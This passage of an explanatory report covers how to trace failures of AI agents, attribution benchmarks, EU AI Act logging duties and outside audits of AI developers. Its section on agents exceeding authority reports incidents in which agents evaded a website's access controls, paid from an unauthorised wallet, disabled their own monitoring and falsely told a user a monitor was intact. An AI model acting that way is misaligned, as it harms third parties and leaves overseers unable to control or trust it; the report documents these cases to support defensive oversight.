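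Neither answer shows who was responsible. It could be whoever introduced the new date format, whoever wrote the prompt or whoever designed the refund tool, since a different choice by any of them could have prevented the refund. When several changes would each have prevented a failure, a replay can't show who should have made one. That depends on who had the duty and the knowledge to act, which the shop has to establish from its change log and the people involved. Jarmak recommends that a named person sign any finding that affects accountability.

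### How often software finds the failing step

Researchers have tried to automate this work in two ways. The first is to sort failures into fixed types. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy, lists 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, such as ignoring another agent's input or ending a task without proper verification. A fixed list lets researchers compare systems, but as Manglik and colleagues point out, it can't reveal failures its creators didn't anticipate.

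The second is automatic failure attribution, in which a model reads a failed run and names the failing step. Early results were poor. In the original 2025 tests on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, a simple method found the right step only about 13% of the time. On TRAIL (2025), another benchmark, the best models scored 11%, according to Manglik and colleagues. AgenTracer (2025) trained a small model for this task. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's training data comprised about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

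Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports these scores on Who&When. The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
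| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The differences between models mean little, because the percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs. The best score on long runs is 11 out of 28, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 58%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmark. Who&When includes each agent's outputs but not its inputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of its failures can't be attributed reliably from this record. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with complete inputs, settings and tool results. Given the full record and the right answer to the task, the best method that didn't use replays identified the responsible component in 65.9% of runs and the failing step in 30.3%. Without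 the inputs and settings, the figure for the failing step fell to 17%. Operators can therefore trace failures much more accurately if they record the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

Replays raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, but the method replayed only single steps and used older models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In one of the three agent systems, 8% of answers were correct for failures in the first third of a run, compared with 52% for failures in the last third.

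Operators usually don't have the right answer either. Without it, step accuracy on TraceElephant fell to 26.1%, or 27.6% with replays. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues designed a method for this situation that also tries to correct for downstream contamination. It first gives each step a suspicion score, which is higher the less the step resembles the ordinary steps that make up most of a collection of failed runs. It then adjusts the score:

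new score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that draw on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that rely heavily on the earlier one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong tool argument scores 4 and the resulting error message, which is the last step of the run, scores 6. With γ at 1, the argument's score rises to 10 while the message's stays at 6, so the method picks the argument. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the method found the failing step in 35.7% of runs from one of TraceElephant's systems and 23.2% from another.

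A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a run, may also reveal more about where the run failed than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier found the failing step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 11–14%. Training the classifier requires labelled failures and access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. Zheng and colleagues tested the method only on small models.

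Detection and attribution are both weakest when the agent leaves something out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that many detectors look for changes in the shape of a run, such as loops. If the agent skips an identity check, the run is one step shorter but otherwise looks ordinary. The shop's fixed rules are much better at finding the omission.

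People don't always agree on the failing step either. When the TraceElephant annotators first labelled runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, by a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. So some of the answers counted as model errors are probably defensible readings of the same run.

At these rates, the shop can use automatic attribution to suggest where a reviewer should look first, but the reviewer should confirm the step with a replay. It would be risky to add up the suggestions over hundreds of runs and repair the step suggested most often. Scoring methods tend to pick steps that are too late, so the refund tool might have the highest total even if most of the mistakes began when the agent read the order.

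### When an agent exceeds its authority

Some failures are actions that the operator never authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 such cases involving its own agents on its disclosure page by 16 October 2026. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

In one case, a government website blocked an agent's request for data, but the agent got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. An automatic grader marked some of the agent's responses as correct and others as incorrect. In another case, an agent under test made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

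These cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and hasn't said how many runs they came from. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) described the disclosure process as internal and voluntary. The cases do suggest searches that the shop could easily run on its own traces. For example, it can look for runs in which a tool refused a call and the agent then reached the same result by another route. It can also search the written reasoning for doubts about permission, although a model may not write them down.

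Two later cases concern the monitoring itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent repairing software on 3 October turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it treated that as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor to match an existing version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

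OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

An operator can protect itself without knowing the motive by keeping the monitoring where the agent can't change it. In the shop, the monitor should run under a separate account, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to edit the monitor, the alerts or the stored record. The returns agent has little opportunity to edit these anyway, since it can only look up orders and pay refunds. A coding agent that maintains the harness is a bigger risk, because its job requires permission to change the code that contains the monitoring. A person should approve any change to the monitoring code.

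Missing records should also trigger an alert. If the daily comparison with the payment provider's list shows far more refunds than the monitor detected, someone should find out why before the agent continues. A monitor run by the model's provider is harder for the agent to reach, but it may not act in time. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an action may already be complete by the time the monitor flags it, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions. The shop therefore still needs a check that runs before any payment goes out.

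An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in a test copy or a replay doesn't guarantee good behaviour in service. An order from "Test Customer 1" for exactly $100 could reveal the test, so the shop should build its tests from real returns, with invented but believable names and addresses. It should then compare how often the agent breaks a rule in those tests with how often reviewers find the same violation in live runs.

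## What laws, standards and outside auditors require

After tracing the coat refund to a change in the date format, the shop could repair the agent and tell nobody. Whether the law requires more depends mainly on what the agent decides. An operator has few specific duties if its agent refunds coats, but will soon have many if its agent assesses borrowers in the EU.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed binding rules on logging and monitoring. Most apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts.

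The Act also distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A shop that builds its own agent around another company's model would normally be both.

| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people to spot risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. |
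| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a serious incident occurs, tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. |
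| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident to the national authority once a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. |

A wrong decision counts as a serious incident only if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

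These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. As of December 2026, no operator has to keep an Article 12 log. Most systems already in service when the duties begin will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. It isn't obvious how to apply that test to an agent whose prompt changes every few weeks.

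Refunding coats is not among the uses in Annex III, so the returns agent would stay outside all five articles even after 2027. If the shop had customers in the EU, it would already have two lighter duties. It would have to make sure those customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the agent disclosed one customer's data to another, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would require the shop to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the disclosure was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

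The shop could come under the stricter rules if it let the same agent decide which customers may pay for a coat in instalments. The agent would then probably be assessing creditworthiness, a use that Annex III lists.

### Guidance, standards and one strict sector

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12. Its standards agency, NIST, publishes voluntary guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends a plan for monitoring systems after deployment, and its 2026 report on monitoring describes open problems. In early 2026 NIST began work on standards for agents, including how to identify an agent and record what it is allowed to do. That work could supply the common fields for approvals and authority that OpenTelemetry's conventions lack.

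Some states have gone further, but their laws cover the companies that develop the most capable models. Illinois's governor signed one such law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, it will require those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on how an organisation manages AI. It includes controls on logging events and monitoring AI systems in operation, and a company can pay an accredited body to certify that it complies. The certificate covers the company's processes, so an assessor would check that the shop had decided which events to log and followed that decision, but wouldn't normally work out whether the coat refund was owed. A separate standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970,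 was still a draft in 2025.

Finance has more exacting rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to record the terms of each customer order, the times at which they received and entered it, the price and the people responsible. Since a 2022 amendment, brokers may store electronic records either in a form that prevents changes or with a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which someone could recreate the original. The rule predates AI agents and leaves open who counts as having entered an order that an agent placed.

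| Text | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach notification | Binding now | Anyone who handles personal data under EU law, including the shop if it has EU customers |
| SEC record rules | Binding now | US brokers |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 26, 72 and 73 | Law; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in January 2028 | Large developers of the most capable models |
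| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Any organisation that chooses it |
| NIST's framework and monitoring report | Guidance | Any organisation that chooses them |
| NIST's standards for agents | In preparation | Nobody yet |

### A compliant log that can't settle the question

Suppose the shop does offer instalments and accepts only payslips from the last 30 days. On 20 April 2028 a customer sends one dated 02/04/2028. The agent reads the date as 4 February, counts 76 days and refuses the request. The log contains the start and end of the run, the model's version, the entry "payslip too old" and the refusal.

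That log could well satisfy Article 12, which sets out the purposes of logging but specifies the fields only for remote biometric identification systems. Logs for those systems must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit decisions. Without the date on the payslip, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the 30-day rule. Nian and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any rule whose required field is missing.

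If the customer complains after seven months, the shop may already have lawfully deleted the log. Article 12 also doesn't require a record from a second source, so an auditor who has the payslip date may still have to rely on the harness that recorded it.

Some of the Act's terms are harder to check than dates. A log can show that a payslip was 18 days old, but not whether six months was "appropriate to the intended purpose" or whether a monitoring plan was proportionate. Nian and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a machine can check and treat such questions as an open problem. A person has to judge them, and needs the log of changes that Ojewale and colleagues recommend, with its approvals and reasons, as much as the record of the agent's actions.

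### From the event to the notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

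A delay in reporting an incident can have two parts, the time until the operator notices and the time until it tells anyone. Most legal deadlines limit only the second. The deadline in Article 73 of the EU AI Act runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it.

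A 15-day rule covering the returns agent's date error, which began on 14 April, would require the shop to report by 6 May if it noticed the error within a week. If it noticed on 30 June, it would have until 15 July, three months after the error began. An operator that monitors badly therefore gets a later deadline. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by making providers look for problems, but it sets no deadline for finding them.

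The Medicare case also raises the question of who should be told about a breach. When an agent enters a portal without permission, the portal's owner is neither the agent's operator nor its customer. Article 73 requires reports to a public authority, but only for high-risk systems, and an agent isn't high-risk merely because it collects data from websites. A separate part of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither rule requires anyone to tell the owner of the affected system, so unless the portal's owner detects the breach itself, it depends on the agent's operator or an authority to tell it.

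Harm is even harder to discover when it builds up slowly. In an example from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital group uses an AI system to draft notes and follow-up plans after patients' visits. Several months later, its safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups for abnormal test results. To find out whether the drafts contributed, the office must know which version and prompt were in use for each visit and how often doctors accepted a draft with few changes. If those records are scattered, a provider could take far longer than 15 days to establish or rule out a causal link.

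### The Auditability Card

An outsider can ask what an operator's records would show before anything goes wrong. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for this purpose, modelled on the short documents that developers publish with their models. It has six questions. The first five follow the five dimensions of auditability, and the last asks what happens when logs are missing or detached from the run. The shop might answer as follows:

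| Question | The shop's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Identity checks, order lookups and refunds, with full arguments, results and times |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Blocked calls, retries and approvals; not the courier's handling of a tracking request |
| Which rules can a machine check? | The six rules on dates, amounts, payment method, identity, repeat refunds and approval; not disputed damage |
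| Whom can the record hold responsible? | The agent's version, and the person who approved each refund over $200 |
| What protects the record? | A hash chain, and a daily comparison with the payment provider's list |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The provider's list shows the payments; nothing replaces the order lookups |

From the last answer, an auditor learns that if the shop lost its logs, nobody could establish from the surviving evidence whether the coat refund was justified. Nian and colleagues' own example is a partly completed card for their tool that checks calls before they run. In it, they acknowledge that the tool has no built-in way to recover lost logs and only partly traces delegation between agents.

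Under the proposal, papers that claim an agent is safe or ready for use would include the card, and benchmarks would require it. Software frameworks could fill in part of it automatically from their settings. But the card has no pass mark, and nobody checks the answers. A team that wrongly believed its harness recorded blocked calls would publish a false card in good faith. The card is most useful as a list of claims for someone else to test, for example by choosing ten runs at random and trying to decide from the record whether each of the six rules was met.

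### What outside reviewers get to see

Most experience with outside review comes from AI developers, whose agents are more powerful than the shop's and whose secrets are more valuable. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has done much of this work. In July 2026, after a wave of incidents, it published a post on how outsiders could investigate them. According to the summary in METR's *Updates*, the post covers the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might require and how to share the findings. In October METR published a proposal on access to transcripts and models, presented as a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. An investigator needs both, because testing a conclusion drawn from a transcript requires replaying the run with the model.

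Two METR reviews of Anthropic from autumn 2026 show how much the terms of an outside review matter. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

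METR's reviewers had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It added that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

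So the public could read all of the review based on little evidence, but only part of the case for the review based on a lot. The right to disclose redactions is valuable partly because readers couldn't otherwise tell which kind of review they had, though such disclosure doesn't let them check the conclusion.

Some agreements also place reviewers in a company's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, the research group Transluce, describes a six-week on-site project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will examine how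 well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's reward. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less access than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Reviewers can also test a company's monitoring instead of reading about it. METR's list of posts includes two such exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October. Each took three weeks and uncovered vulnerabilities that were new to the reviewers. The shop could run a small version by asking someone outside the team to try to get a planted bad refund past its checks.

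A company's access to the evaluator's material matters too, because a company that sees the test questions could prepare for them. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. The same article covers AVERI, which promotes audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which sets out AVERI's founding framework, defines four levels of assurance and argues that a credible audit depends on deep and secure access to non-public information.

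### Independence, confidentiality and pay

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and rule out anyone who owns shares in the company under review. METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers, but developers do give it large amounts of free model access. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably pay for some of that access if a developer withdrew it, though not for access to unreleased models.

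Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that money isn't the main problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Gyges points out that a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

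The point about authority seems the stronger of the two. Friendships may bias a reviewer, but readers who know about them can allow for that, whereas they have nothing to assess if the company ended the arrangement before the review took place. The Illinois law will partly solve this by making audits compulsory, but developers will still commission them, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The shop's finance department is a poor judge of an agent it paid for. An auditor appointed by the payment provider or an insurer would have less reason to please the shop.

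A reviewer who has access to secrets must also protect them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and a codename for each unreleased model. Only the researchers who work on an evaluation can see that model's output. Staff practise answering awkward questions and avoid even confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because that narrows down which models they do have. These precautions take time and don't remove the risk. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that no sensitive information leaked. In one of them, attackers stole a key for using public models. A shop that gives an auditor 10,000 conversations containing customers' addresses takes a similar risk, so it should share only a sample when that is enough.

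Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" developers is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. If auditors have to rely on private judgement, nobody else can learn from it how to set a standard.

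This objection is much weaker for the returns agent. An auditor can refute the claim "Every refund over $200 had prior approval" by finding one such refund that lacked it. An operator with narrow rules and a good record can get real assurance from an ordinary auditor today, but the developer of the underlying model can't yet offer the same assurance for its broadest claims.

### Whether the law should require records

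Records should be compulsory mainly because nobody can create them afterwards. An operator also has little motive to keep records that might be used against it. If the shop's log omits approvals, the shop can answer every accusation of an unapproved refund by saying there isn't enough evidence. The SEC's rules remove this advantage by making a missing record a violation in itself. The SEC has fined brokers heavily for failing to preserve staff messages, without having to prove what the messages contained.

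Coordination is also a problem. Ojewale and colleagues describe AI systems as the product of a chain of companies, in which one supplies the model, another adapts it and a third deploys it. No company controls the whole record, and each gains little from adding identifiers that mainly help the others. A legal requirement could make them all use the same identifiers.

Nian and colleagues offer some evidence that developers don't do enough by default. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 44% of them classed as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. But these are security weaknesses rather than missing records, the researchers used their own scanner, and commercial products may be better. More direct evidence comes from the finding that none of sixteen frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check.

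Storage cost is the weakest objection for a service like the shop's, which would need about a gigabyte a week. Staff time costs more, since someone has to work out which facts each rule depends on, answer auditors' questions and keep old formats readable. A company with a hundred agents could spread that work over all of them, but a shop with one agent and two developers might give up the agent. This supports tying duties to how a system is used, as the AI Act does, though an agent used outside Annex III can then make costly mistakes without any duty to log them.

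Privacy is a stronger objection. A complete log of returns would reveal a great deal about customers who did nothing wrong, and Nian and colleagues do not say how much of it an operator can omit or redact without undermining an audit. A legislator who requires "comprehensive" logs would therefore be putting the audit ahead of customers' privacy without knowing whether the auditor needs complete logs.

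The remaining objection is that companies will produce paperwork that assures nobody. With the payslip log, for example, the shop would pay for storage, pass an inspection and still be unable to explain the refusal. This objection applies to vague duties, but not to all duties. A law could require the record of every payment, refusal or disclosure of personal data to contain each fact that the operator's own rules depend on, as the system received it. An inspector could test compliance by picking past decisions and trying to judge them from the record. This requirement would be shorter than most logging standards, and operators would collect less personal data than if they kept full transcripts. It would also give them a reason to write fewer or vaguer rules, so it would work only where the law or a regulator sets some of the rules, as the SEC does for brokers.
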